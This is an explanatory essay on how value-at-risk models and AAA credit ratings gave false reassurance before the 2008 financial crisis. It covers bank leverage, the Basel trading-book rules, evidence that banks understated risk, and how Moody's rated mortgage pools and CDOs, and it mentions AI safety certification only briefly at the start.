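# Risk models and credit ratings as false reassurance before the 2008 financial crisis, and the comparison with AI safety certification

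## Bank capital, leverage and the claim of false reassurance

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks, insurers and regulators relied on statistical models and credit ratings to judge how much a position could lose. Many of the most damaging positions had carried a low risk estimate or a top rating. The forecasts may simply have been wrong, but a stronger claim is that they helped cause the losses, because firms that trusted them, or could cite them, built bigger positions with less capital than they otherwise would have. A similar question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers publish test results, written safety arguments and outside assessments to support decisions to release a system. In finance, a mistaken number could do so much harm because of how banks pay for what they own.

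### How a bank funds itself

A bank borrows from people who may want their money back soon and lends to people who will repay over many years. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes this using a balance sheet. One side lists the bank's assets, such as mortgages, business loans, government bonds and cash. The other side lists where the money for them came from. Most of it is debt, either deposits from households and firms or wholesale funding, which is borrowing from other banks, pension funds and similar institutions. The rest is capital, the bank's own funds. Capital is mostly equity, meaning what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. The two sides always have the same total, so equity equals assets minus debts.

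Bank capital is a source of funding that the bank has already spent on loans and bonds, although bankers often speak of "holding" it. It is valuable because the bank never has to pay it back. When a borrower defaults, the bank removes the loan from its assets and its equity shrinks by the same amount, but it still owes its depositors just as much. Once losses exceed equity, the bank's debts exceed its assets and it is insolvent.

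A bank doesn't need capital for the losses it expects, because the interest it charges can cover them. Farag and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. If it charges a little over 5% interest, it breaks even. Equity covers any losses beyond that, and these are much harder to estimate. Past losses are a poor guide when many borrowers default at once, or when the houses behind the mortgages have dropped in price. Deciding how much equity is enough therefore means estimating a loss that may have no close precedent, and models and ratings supply that estimate.

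A bank can also fail while it still has equity. It cannot call in a 25-year mortgage just because a depositor wants cash, so if enough depositors and other lenders ask for their money at once (a run), it has to sell assets quickly at low prices. The losses reduce its equity, which gives the remaining lenders a reason to withdraw too.

Regulators therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of regulatory capital, which is loss-absorbing funding, mostly equity. They can measure it against total assets, or they can first multiply each asset by a risk weight, a percentage reflecting how risky they consider it. A bank with mostly low-weighted assets can look well capitalised on the second measure but very thinly capitalised on the first.

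### Leverage at 10, 25 and 40 to 1

Leverage is assets divided by equity. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, gives an example in *Origins of the Crisis*. A firm buys $100 of assets with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money, so its leverage is 10. If the assets fall to $90, its equity is gone. The fall that wipes out the equity is one divided by the leverage, so it is 10% at 10 to 1, 4% at 25 to 1 and 2.5% at 40 to 1.

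Firms accept this because leverage also multiplies profit. If the assets earn 5% a year and the debt costs 4.5%, shareholders earn 5% on their own money and 0.5% on everything the firm has borrowed. The table shows this for a firm with $100 of assets, along with the effect of a 2% fall in asset prices.

| Leverage | Equity | Yearly return on equity | Equity after a 2% fall | Leverage after the fall | Sales needed to restore the old leverage |
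|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | 9.5% | $8 | 12 | $18 |
| 25 | $4 | 17% | $2 | 49 | $48 |
| 40 | $2.50 | 24.5% | $0.50 | 196 | $78 |

The last column matters most for the system as a whole. A firm leveraged 10 to 1 can absorb the fall and trim its holdings. A firm leveraged 40 to 1 is barely solvent after the fall, and would have to sell $78 of its remaining $98 of assets to return to its original leverage. If other firms own the same assets and also need to reduce their leverage, their sales push the price down again, and another 2% fall makes the most leveraged firms insolvent.

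Real firms ran at these levels. Leverage at the five major American investment banks reached 40 to 1 in 2007 by one measure, according to a passage in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission the US Congress created, that Slate quotes in *Hock Around the Clock*. Slate also cites the report for a rise at Citigroup, a commercial bank, from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 at the end of 2007. Bear Stearns, one of the five investment banks, had a ratio of 38 to 1 counting only tangible equity, according to a 2010 hearing of the commission. These ratios depend on the definition used and can leave out some assets. Banks kept some mortgage bonds in separate legal entities, off their own balance sheets and outside the capital rules. The FDIC puts these entities' assets at $400 billion by 2007, three times the 2004 figure.

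### The crisis in outline

American house prices peaked in mid-2006 and then fell by more than 30%. As borrowers defaulted, mortgage-backed securities (MBS), which are bonds paid from a pool of mortgages, lost value, and from the summer of 2007 short-term lenders grew unwilling to lend against them. According to the FDIC, Bear Stearns suffered a run on March 12, 2008 and could not borrow in its usual overnight market the next day, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. In September the government let Lehman Brothers, another large investment bank, go bankrupt and then rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission believed this reversal added to the panic.

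### The claim

Thin equity and short-term debt explain why a modest fall in asset prices did so much damage, but not why so many well-staffed, supervised firms had left themselves so little room for losses. *The Turner Review*, published in March 2009 by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, offered one answer. It argued that mathematical sophistication "ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance" that people could safely ignore plainer signs of danger, such as rapid lending and fast-growing balance sheets.

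The FSA was mainly concerned with value-at-risk, which uses past price movements to estimate a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Its main evidence is that from about 2003 the assets of many commercial and investment banks rose steeply relative to their equity, while risk-adjusted measures showed no such rise, so anyone who watched only the adjusted measures would have missed it. The divergence is suggestive, but it would also have appeared if banks had really been moving into safer assets. The later losses rule out that explanation for many of the assets, but they do not show that the reassuring figures caused the balance sheets to grow.

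Here, a risk certificate is any model output, rating, approval or assessment indicating that a risk is low or acceptable. False reassurance is a risk certificate that leads people to take or tolerate more risk than they would have without it, and more than is safe.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave a somewhat different account, blaming human action and inaction and expressly not "computer models gone haywire". It also found that financial firms and rating agencies had let models replace judgment, and that too often "risk management became risk justification". If managers chose positions first and then looked for numbers to justify them, the numbers didn't reassure anyone in the ordinary sense. They could still have raised exposure, since a trader may need them to get a position past a committee or a supervisor. But if the position would have been approved anyway, the numbers made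 no difference to exposure. The models' effect on exposure therefore depends largely on which case was more common.

### Three routes from certificate to risk

The most mechanical effect of a lower risk weight is that it permits a bank to lend more against the same equity. If a rule requires $8 of equity for every $100 of risk-weighted assets, $8 supports $100 of loans at a weight of 100% and $200 at a weight of 50%. A banker can use the extra room without believing that the loans are safer. High credit ratings similarly allow pension funds and other investors to buy bonds when their mandates restrict them to highly rated ones.

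Private lenders set similar limits. A lender who takes securities as collateral lends less than they are worth, and the gap, called the haircut, limits how much the borrower can buy with borrowed money. The FSA explains that lenders typically base haircuts on a mix of ratings and value-at-risk estimates. International Monetary Fund figures reproduced by the FSA put the typical haircut on asset-backed securities at 3 to 5% in April 2007, which allows leverage of 20 to 1 or more. By August 2008, when holders most needed to borrow, the haircut was 50 to 60%, which allows 2 to 1 at best.

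The more familiar route is that people believe the certificate and buy more. The FSA describes how this can become a cycle in which stable prices lead to a low estimate of risk, the low estimate attracts more money into the market, and the extra buying keeps prices stable, so the next estimate is even lower. On this account, the danger to the system may be greatest when measured risk is lowest. Investors who bought mortgage securities because they were rated AAA, the top grade, were reassured in the same way without using a model of their own.

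The FSA's remark is mostly about distraction. A board can ask how fast lending is growing, and how large the balance sheet is relative to equity, without any mathematics. A reassuring figure makes these questions seem unnecessary, and a complicated one makes directors feel unqualified to press them. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The position may have grown for other reasons, such as fees or bonuses, but because of the rating, nobody at the top stopped it. This is why the definition of false reassurance covers risks that people tolerate as well as risks that they take.

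One certificate can work by all three routes at once, and in practice they are hard to separate. Trying to separate them is still useful because they leave different evidence and need different remedies. A regulator who rewrites the capital rule removes the permission but does not change what investors believe about the ratings. Warning investors that ratings are fallible may weaken that belief, but it does not affect a fund whose mandate still requires AAA.

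### Risk compensation

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking back part of a safety gain as extra risk. The usual starting point is Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which studied features that the American government had made compulsory in cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, and he found no fall in deaths, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. The result remains contested. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, set it against studies in which belts and safety standards substantially cut deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour but a much larger benefit from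 the devices. A traffic-safety text on the website Science Serving Society describes drivers' reactions on a scale, f. At f = 0 drivers do not react and the engineering gain arrives in full; between 0 and −1 they take back part of it; at −1 they take back all of it; and below −1 the measure makes the roads more dangerous.

The analogy between seat belts and risk estimates is imperfect, and the difference should worry a bank. A seat belt protects the wearer whatever he believes about it, so he is worse off only if he becomes careless enough to outweigh that protection. Pedestrians get no protection from his belt, so any less careful driving puts them at more risk immediately. A risk estimate makes a portfolio safer only if somebody acts on it by selling a bad position or adding equity. If it merely encourages more buying, even a small increase adds risk, because the estimate itself provides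 no protection to offset it.

### What would count as evidence

Showing that a certificate gave false reassurance requires comparing what people did with what they would have done without it, and then showing that what they did went beyond what was safe. An error in the certificate is not enough, because a badly mistaken rating may do no harm if no one relied on it. A rise in exposure after certification is not enough either, because the rise may be justified. If an engineer correctly finds that a bridge is stronger than people had thought, heavier lorries should use it.

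Nobody can observe how much risk banks would have taken without the ratings and models, but some evidence comes close. The best is a change in a rule or rating, with other conditions constant, followed by a change in exposure at the firms it affected but not at others. Documents from the time can show that a committee approved a position because of its rating or model result. Bankers' later accounts are weaker evidence, because someone who has lost billions has a strong reason to blame the model.

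Other causes could also have produced much of the growth on their own. The FSA points to low interest rates. In 1990 an investor could earn over 3% a year above inflation on British or American government bonds. In the five years before the FSA's review the figure was below 2%, so anything that offered a little more looked attractive. Farag and colleagues add that banks which expect a public rescue run with less capital than they otherwise would. Households, which had no value-at-risk models, also borrowed heavily in the same years, which suggests that cheap credit was encouraging everyone to borrow. But households are an imperfect comparison group, because many of their mortgages reached investors as bonds that sold because of their ratings. Evidence that exposure was already rising before a certificate was introduced, or rose as fast at firms that never had it, would count against the claim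 of false reassurance.

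## Value-at-risk and the growth of bank trading books

Value-at-risk (VaR), the measure behind the FSA's complaint about false assurance, is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. Banks developed it in the early 1990s for their trading desks, which hold bonds, shares, currencies and contracts whose value depends on them. VaR expresses the risk of all these holdings as one sum of money, so a manager can compare a currency desk with a bond desk, or today's risk with last month's. Regulators soon adopted it to decide how much capital a bank needed for its trading book, the positions it holds to trade.

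### How banks calculate it

The easiest method to follow is historical simulation. Suppose a bank has a $200 million portfolio and wants its one-day VaR at 99%. It collects the daily price changes of everything in the portfolio over the past 500 trading days and applies each day's changes to the positions it holds now. This gives 500 possible results for tomorrow, which it ranks from worst to best. Since 1% of 500 is five, the VaR is the sixth-largest loss, which only five results exceed. If the six worst losses are $9 million, $3.4 million, $2.6 million, $2.3 million, $2.1 million and $2 million, the VaR is $2 million.

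A bank can instead assume that price changes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and use past data only to estimate their spread. The worst 1% of days then begins 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 0.43% has a VaR of about 1% of its value. A third method, Monte Carlo simulation, draws thousands of random scenarios from an estimated distribution and ranks the results. Under each method, the bank must choose how much history to use and how to weight it, and these choices affect the result. In 1995 Beder applied eight common methods to the same three hypothetical portfolios and got VaR figures that differed by up to a factor of fourteen.

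A 99% one-day VaR is the loss a bank should expect to exceed on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 days a year. In the lecture slides *Failures in Risk Management and Regulations*, Danielsson (2013) points out that such a loss is hardly an extreme event, and that managers and supervisors preferred the 99% level partly because rarer losses are much harder to model.

The calculation does not measure how large the losses are on the 2.5 days. If the worst of the 500 results had been a loss of $90 million instead of $9 million, the VaR would still be $2 million. A trader with a VaR limit can therefore sell a contract that earns a small fee on most days and loses $50 million on one day in 200 without adding to a 99% VaR, because the chance of the loss is only 0.5%. The Swiss bank UBS carried some of its mortgage positions at a VaR of zero. Danielsson argues that managing a portfolio to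 a VaR target reduces the risk around the target and raises the risk of very large, rare losses.

### The 1996 amendment

The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, writes capital standards that national regulators put into force. Its first accord, in 1988, dealt with loans. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for trading risks, and banks asked to use their own models instead. The committee agreed, on terms described in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). A bank had to compute VaR every day at 99% confidence, over a ten-day holding period, from at least one year of price data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average of the past 60 business days. National regulators had until the end of 1997 to apply these rules. The American version, in the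 Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), went further by requiring banks with significant market risk to use their own VaR models.

For a $10 billion trading book with a one-day VaR of $10 million, the rules let a bank estimate the ten-day VaR by multiplying by the square root of ten, which gives about $32 million. The capital charge is three times that, about $95 million, or just under 1% of the book. Under the 1988 accord, $10 billion of ordinary corporate loans required $800 million of capital. The square-root shortcut is accurate only if each day's losses are independent of the previous day's, and in a crisis bad days tend to come together.

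The Committee wrote that price movements often have "fat tails" (more extreme moves than a normal distribution would produce), that volatility can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It gave these weaknesses as reasons for multiplying VaR by three. Many banks replied that the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee also acknowledged that a short data period could produce a very low measure of risk after an unusually long calm, but it kept the one-year minimum, partly because its tests suggested that the minimum would make results more consistent across banks.

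Multiplying VaR by three is a reasonable allowance for a model that is wrong by a factor of two or three. But it adds no capital for a position with a VaR of zero, and if a calm year halves the VaR, the required capital halves too.

### How lower measured risk raises leverage

Managers can also tie a bank's size to VaR without any regulator's help, by keeping it at a fixed share of equity. Call that share *k*, and call VaR per dollar of assets *v*. The bank's VaR is then *v* times its assets, and it must equal *k* times its equity, so

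leverage = assets / equity = *k* / *v*.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of equity and sets *k* at 20%, so its VaR can be $2 billion. If *v* is 2%, it can hold $100 billion of assets, which is leverage of 10. If markets then calm down and *v* falls to 1%, the same VaR limit allows $200 billion of assets. Funding the increase entirely with debt raises leverage to 20. A director who looks only at the ratio of VaR to equity sees 20% on both dates, but a 5% fall in asset prices would now wipe out the equity, compared with 10% before.

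The process is harsher in reverse. If prices drop by 2% and *v* goes back to 2%, the bank has $196 billion of assets and $6 billion of equity. Its VaR limit is now $1.2 billion, enough for $60 billion of assets, so it has to sell $136 billion. Other banks with the same rule will be selling at the same time.

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested how closely firms followed a rule of keeping VaR in proportion to equity. They used the VaR figures disclosed by eight American firms: Bank of America, Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and the five big investment banks. Between 2001 and early 2007, VaR per dollar of assets stayed within a narrow band. In the crisis it rose by more than five times its pre-2007 standard deviation. Average leverage fell by a similarly unusual amount between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, while the ratio of VaR to equity barely moved.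 This is what the rule implies, since the banks were shrinking about as fast as measured risk was growing. Across the whole investment-banking sector from 1990 to 2012, debt changed nearly dollar for dollar with assets, and equity hardly responded.

The fit is weaker over the whole period. If the rule held exactly, halving *v* would double leverage. In regressions on the five investment banks, a halving of *v* went with leverage an estimated 30 to 40% higher. The relationship came close to the full prediction only from the third quarter of 2007 to the end of 2009. The evidence is therefore strongest for banks cutting back in the crash and weaker for the claim that falling VaR drove the boom. Average leverage at the eight firms rose only slightly before March 2008, and their measured risk was already low and steady.

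Adrian and Shin explain the VaR rule as a limit set by a bank's lenders. Shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while lenders share the losses once equity is gone, so lenders cap the bank's leverage at a level where it still prefers sound assets. For a broad class of loss distributions, this cap keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, which is equivalent to the VaR rule. If this is right, banks would have borrowed more in calm times even if regulators had never adopted VaR. But lenders have to estimate risk too, and their estimates came largely from the same recent prices. Banks' own VaR figures also reacted slowly. The risk implied by options on their shares peaked in December 2008, while VaR per dollar of assets peaked six months later because the calculation still included calmer data.

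### Trading books in 2007

The FSA identifies two reasons why banks' leverage and their risk-adjusted figures diverged after 2003. Most of the growth was in trading books, where capital requirements were very light, and VaR estimates of the risk per dollar of positions generally fell. The FSA gives 2007 figures for four unnamed banks, estimated from their annual reports.

| Bank | Trading assets as a share of all assets | Market-risk capital as a share of trading assets | Market-risk capital as a share of all required capital |
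|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 4 | 27% | 1.1% | 7% |

Bank 3 held more than half of its assets in the trading book, and market risk rules required only $1 of capital for every $1,000 of those assets. This low ratio does not by itself prove that the requirement was too low. Many trading positions offset others, such as a bond and a contract that gains when the bond falls, so gross assets overstate the combined risk.

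The contents of the trading books are more damaging to the rule. Regulators had designed the treatment for things a bank could sell quickly, such as government bonds and major currency contracts. Over the following decade banks put more and more complex credit products into their trading books, partly because the same products would have needed more capital in the banking book, which holds ordinary loans. This is a case of a certificate leading to risk by permitting it. Part of the growth came from moving securities from one book to the other, which did not itself change a bank's exposure. But the move also freed capital, which the bank could use to buy something else.

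The FSA made four criticisms of the technique:

- Banks often used about a year of data, so one calm year was enough to start the cycle of low estimates and heavier buying.
- Models frequently assumed a normal distribution, although real markets produce far more extreme moves.
- Each model treated the bank as too small to affect prices and as acting independently of other firms, when in fact many firms sold the same assets together.
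- The whole method assumes that past price movements are a fair sample of future ones, which may not be true of economies.

A bank can fix the first problem by using more data. It can partly address the second and third by stress testing, which means calculating its losses in a severe scenario without estimating how likely that scenario is. The fourth would limit any model built on past prices. The FSA notes that VaR measures still indicated low risk in spring 2007.

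### The summer of 2007

That summer, several funds that traded on mathematical models lost heavily within a few days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Matthew Rothman, a Lehman Brothers analyst, said that events that models predicted would happen once in 10,000 years had happened on three successive days. Danielsson quotes both remarks.

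Under a normal distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations has a probability of about 3 in 10<sup>138</sup> on any given day. Even a five-standard-deviation loss should occur only once in about 14,000 years of trading, which is close to Rothman's figure. When such losses occur several days in a row, a wrong model is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. The distribution may have had fatter tails than the modellers assumed, they may have greatly underestimated its standard deviation, or both. If the true standard deviation were five times their estimate, a loss they calculated as 25 standard deviations would actually be five.

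Viniar was talking about funds that Goldman managed, so his remark is better evidence about this type of model than about the capital behind the bank's own trading book. It also provides no evidence about whether the funds would have held smaller positions with a better model.

Regulators had heard the objections years earlier. In 2001, while the Basel Committee was preparing its second accord, Basel II, Danielsson, Charles Goodhart and other academics published *An Academic Response to Basel II*. They called VaR a poor-quality measure of risk, objected to the square-root shortcut and recommended a measure that accounted for the size of losses beyond the cutoff. Basel II nevertheless carried over the trading-book rules unchanged.

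### The practitioners' defence

Many people who work with VaR think critics blame it for failing at something it was never meant to do. In interviews in 2018 and 2019, twenty risk managers, traders, regulators and others in Ireland and Britain mostly said that VaR had performed as they expected. It gave them a threshold that losses would exceed on 1% of days, and they had never treated it as a worst case. They attributed the failure to how people further from the models interpreted the number.

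They also questioned whether VaR controlled banks. Many banks ran one model for their own risk management and another for the regulator. A 2012 McKinsey review found that half of the banks it examined did this. Required capital also didn't depend only on the model, since supervisors could demand more if they were dissatisfied with the result. One interviewee added that it was unfair to blame Basel II, which most banks had hardly begun to use when the crisis started.

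This last point is weak for trading books, because regulators had accepted VaR models there since the 1990s. The separation of models is a more serious objection. If a bank's managers never looked at the regulatory figure, it could not have reassured them into buying more. But it could still have allowed them to buy more, because the capital requirement depended on it whether they trusted it or not. The interviews also took place a decade after the crisis, with people who had reasons to defend their profession, and by then supervisors had become much more willing to demand extra capital.

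### Banks that understated their risk

If VaR had little effect on capital requirements, banks would have had little reason to understate it. The frequency of breaches, or days when losses exceed VaR, is better evidence of understatement than the size of a loss. A correct 99% VaR should be breached on average one day in a hundred, however risky the portfolio is, but it doesn't limit how large the losses on those days can be. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on the positions of a trader known as the "London Whale", and even a loss of that size could fall within the 1%.

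Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2014), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches, the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR, at 18 large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2012. A correct 99% model should produce about 0.63 breaches in a quarter of about 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.62 per quarter over the whole period, but only 0.08 during the boom from 2002 to 2006, and 1.64 from 2007 to 2009. A supervisor who checked the record before 2007 would have concluded that the models were cautious.

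Banks had more breaches when they were short of capital. After a one-standard-deviation fall in its equity, a bank had 1.32 more breaches in the next quarter, about twice the average. Such a bank may well have been taking more risk, but that should raise its VaR without changing how often breaches occur. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

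Models may still simply have got worse at banks in trouble. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the penalty for breaches. Regulators compare a year of VaR figures with the actual results, a procedure called backtesting. A bank with up to four breaches is in the green zone and keeps its multiplier of three. With five to nine it is in the yellow zone, with a higher multiplier and closer supervision, and at ten it enters the red zone, where the multiplier is four. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty, so it has less to lose by understating its risk than a bank with four breaches. Model quality should not change suddenly between four breaches and five, yet banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it.

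Backtesting is also a weak check. If a model understates risk, so that losses exceed VaR on 2% of days instead of 1%, and the days are independent, it has about a 44% chance of finishing a 250-day year with four or fewer breaches, which brings no penalty.

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used disclosures by 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to examine which modelling choices lower reported risk. Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported risk about 10% higher than others, and those that used more than the minimum year of data reported risk about 50% higher. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. Outside volatile periods, the less conservative choices did not lead to frequent breaches or penalties.

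Both studies support the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's view that risk management often became risk justification, and they also show that banks relied on value-at-risk most when they were short of capital. They explain less about how banks built up their large positions, because the effect found by Begley and colleagues was strongest in periods of financial stress, when the mortgage securities were already on the books.

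### From VaR to expected shortfall

After the crisis, the Basel Committee first revised the old measure. From the end of 2011, banks had to add a "stressed" VaR, calculated from a year of data that included the crisis, and new capital charges for default risk and complex securities. The FSA had expected these changes to more than triple the capital requirement for some trading books.

The Committee then replaced VaR with expected shortfall in setting trading-book capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the cutoff. For the $200 million portfolio, the five worst losses average $3.9 million. If the worst loss were $90 million instead of $9 million, the average would rise to $20.1 million, while the VaR would stay at $2 million. The new rules use the worst 2.5% of days instead of the worst 1%. For a normal distribution, the old and new measures are almost the same,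 at about 2.3 standard deviations, so the change matters only when the tail is fatter than normal.

Expected shortfall also avoids a problem with VaR, which is that a portfolio's VaR can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. If two unrelated bonds each have a 0.7% chance of a $100 loss, the 99% VaR of each is zero. The chance that at least one fails is 1.4%, so the pair has a VaR of $100. A bank that held the bonds on separate desks and calculated each desk's VaR separately would find no risk. At 97.5%, expected shortfall is $28 for each bond and $56 for the pair.

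Banks and supervisors still use VaR to validate models, and several of the practitioners interviewed in 2018 and 2019 expected to keep managing daily risk with it because the new calculation was too unwieldy. Some also said that the same forecasting engine would produce both numbers. Banks still have room for discretion, and Mariathasan and colleagues note that expected shortfall is more sensitive than VaR to how much past data a bank chooses to use.

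## AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities

Unlike banks that used value-at-risk, many buyers of mortgage-backed securities had no loss estimate of their own. They relied on letter grades from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Fitch, the three companies that dominated the rating of bonds. Grades from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to BBB (Baa at Moody's) count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and gave Aaa to 90% of them by value, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Subprime mortgages, which lenders make to people with weak credit records, backed many of these securities.

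### From mortgages to AAA bonds

To make such a security, a bank puts a pool of mortgages into a legal entity that exists only to hold them. The entity pays for the mortgages by selling bonds in tranches. Borrowers' payments go to the top tranche first and then down the order, so any shortfall falls on the bottom tranche first. The Commission's staff give these proportions for a typical pool.

| Tranche | Share of the pool | Starts to lose when the pool has lost | Worthless when the pool has lost |
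|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| A and AA | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| BBB | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| BB and equity | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Holders of the AAA bonds lose nothing until losses reach a fifth of the money lent. If the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan, 40% of the borrowers would have to default first. An investor can therefore expect many subprime borrowers to default and still consider the AAA bonds safe.

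The BBB tranche is much more fragile because it is so thin. A pool loss of 2% leaves it intact, but a loss of 5% wipes it out. In real deals the borrowers' interest exceeded what bondholders received, and the excess absorbed some losses first, but the tranche was still hard to sell. Bankers therefore set up collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bought BBB tranches from many pools and issued their own tranches against them. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, quotes a Credit Suisse banker telling a conference, "So we created the investor." At the height of the boom, CDOs were buying virtually all the BBB tranches.

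In the staff's example of a CDO built this way, 76% of the new bonds are AAA, 14% are A or AA, 6% are BBB and 4% are equity. The AAA holders start to lose money when losses on the CDO's assets pass 24%, so they appear better protected than AAA holders in the original pool, whose losses start at 20%. The next table shows what happens if every pool behind the CDO suffers the same loss.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the CDO's AAA bonds | Loss on the original AAA bonds |
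|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 4% | 67% | 56% | 0% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The CDO's AAA bonds have the same rating as the AAA bonds of the original pools, but if every mortgage pool loses 5%, the CDO's bonds are worthless while the original pools' bonds still have three-quarters of their cushion against losses. The argument for rating the CDO's bonds AAA was that the pools would not all lose money together. If losses wipe out one in five of the BBB tranches and leave the rest untouched, the CDO's AAA holders are still paid in full.

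### Correlation

Suppose a CDO holds two bonds. Each promises $1 and has a 5% chance of default, in which case it pays nothing. The CDO sells two claims of $1, and the senior claim receives the first dollar the bonds pay, so it fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both defaulting is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 5%, and the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

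The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, which has a 9.75% chance if defaults are independent and a 5% chance if the bonds always default together. In both cases the two claims' chances of failure add up to 10%, because dividing the payments does not change how much the bonds lose in total. The correlation affects how that loss is split between the claims. Someone who underestimates it will expect too much of the loss to fall on the junior claim and will overestimate the safety of the senior claim.

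Real bonds fall between these extremes. If *p* is each bond's chance of default and *ρ* is the default correlation (0 for independent bonds, 1 for bonds that always default together), then

chance that both default = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

### What the top grade claimed

S&P and Fitch graded bonds by their probability of default. Moody's used expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. Its benchmark for an Aaa bond was an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on $1 million. If a default cost investors everything, that limit would equal a default probability of one in 62,500. For Baa1, the highest of the three Baa grades, the limit was 0.605%, or $6,050 on $1 million, nearly 400 times as much.

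A few good years of data on a new kind of bond cannot show whether its chance of default is one in 60,000 or one in 600. The evidence for the AAA ratings on CDOs in the 2000s therefore consisted almost entirely of a model and its assumptions.

### How Moody's rated mortgage pools

From about 1996 to the end of 2006, Moody's rated subprime pools by first estimating the loss it expected on the whole pool. Analysts adjusted this estimate for features of the loans, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and whether the borrower had documented any income. Raising the average loan by ten percentage points of the house's value raised the expected loss from 0.82% to 1.39% in one sample pool and from 2.96% to 4.76% in a riskier one. Moody's then multiplied the result by a factor for the lender's quality, which was below one for lenders it trusted and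 above one for those it did not.

Since the estimate could be wrong, the analysts drew a curve of possible losses around it. They used a lognormal curve, which never goes below zero and has a long tail towards large losses, and they made it narrower for pools with many loans spread over many regions. For a tranche with a cushion of *C* beneath it, they took every pool loss *L* larger than *C*, multiplied the excess by its probability and added up the results:

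expected loss on the tranche = sum of (*L* − *C*) × probability of *L*.

If the pool loses $3 million and the cushion is $1 million, the excess is $2 million. Moody's converted the total into a reduction in the bond's yield and looked up the matching grade.

In 2003 Moody's introduced a more elaborate model, which ran each loan through 1,250 scenarios for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across these scenarios, but some scenarios could have included falling prices, so the average alone does not prove that the model excluded a crash. Moody's first used the model for prime mortgages and for Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime. It began phasing in a subprime version only in late 2006, when house prices were already falling, so the older method produced most of the subprime ratings that failed.

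An analyst then presented the results to a committee, which voted on the ratings. The committee could depart from the model, so published ratings could differ from modelled ones, as the Commission's staff note. Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, maintains in his written testimony, *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010), that CDO committees based their decisions largely on the model.

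### How Moody's rated CDOs

To rate a CDO, Moody's took the grade that its own mortgage group had given each BBB tranche and looked up the default probability for that grade, without examining the mortgages again. Any mistake in the tranche's rating, whether from borrower fraud or poor lending, therefore carried over into the CDO's rating.

Until 2005 Moody's handled correlation by replacing the CDO's actual bonds with a smaller number of imaginary independent ones, so the rating depended on how many independent bonds the analyst thought the portfolio was equivalent to. Witt gives the example of 100 BBB bonds worth $1 million each, which an analyst might represent as ten independent bonds of $10 million, each with a 5% chance of total loss. A senior claim of $70 million fails only if more than three of the ten default. The chance of that is about 0.1%, slightly too high for an Aaa rating.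 With 20 independent bonds, the chance drops to about 0.003%, and the claim clearly qualifies as Aaa.

That number came from the correlation assumptions. Moody's assumed a default correlation of 14% between two subprime bonds. In the two-bond example, this makes the chance that both default about 0.9%, almost four times the figure for independent bonds but far below the 5% for bonds that always default together. Moody's had little data for its first set of assumptions because few such bonds had ever defaulted. Witt told the Commission that Moody's "made them up" by asking analysts in each area how closely related they thought the bonds were. Moody's had already published a milder admission that its assumptions rested on prior views about how different kinds of asset were related.

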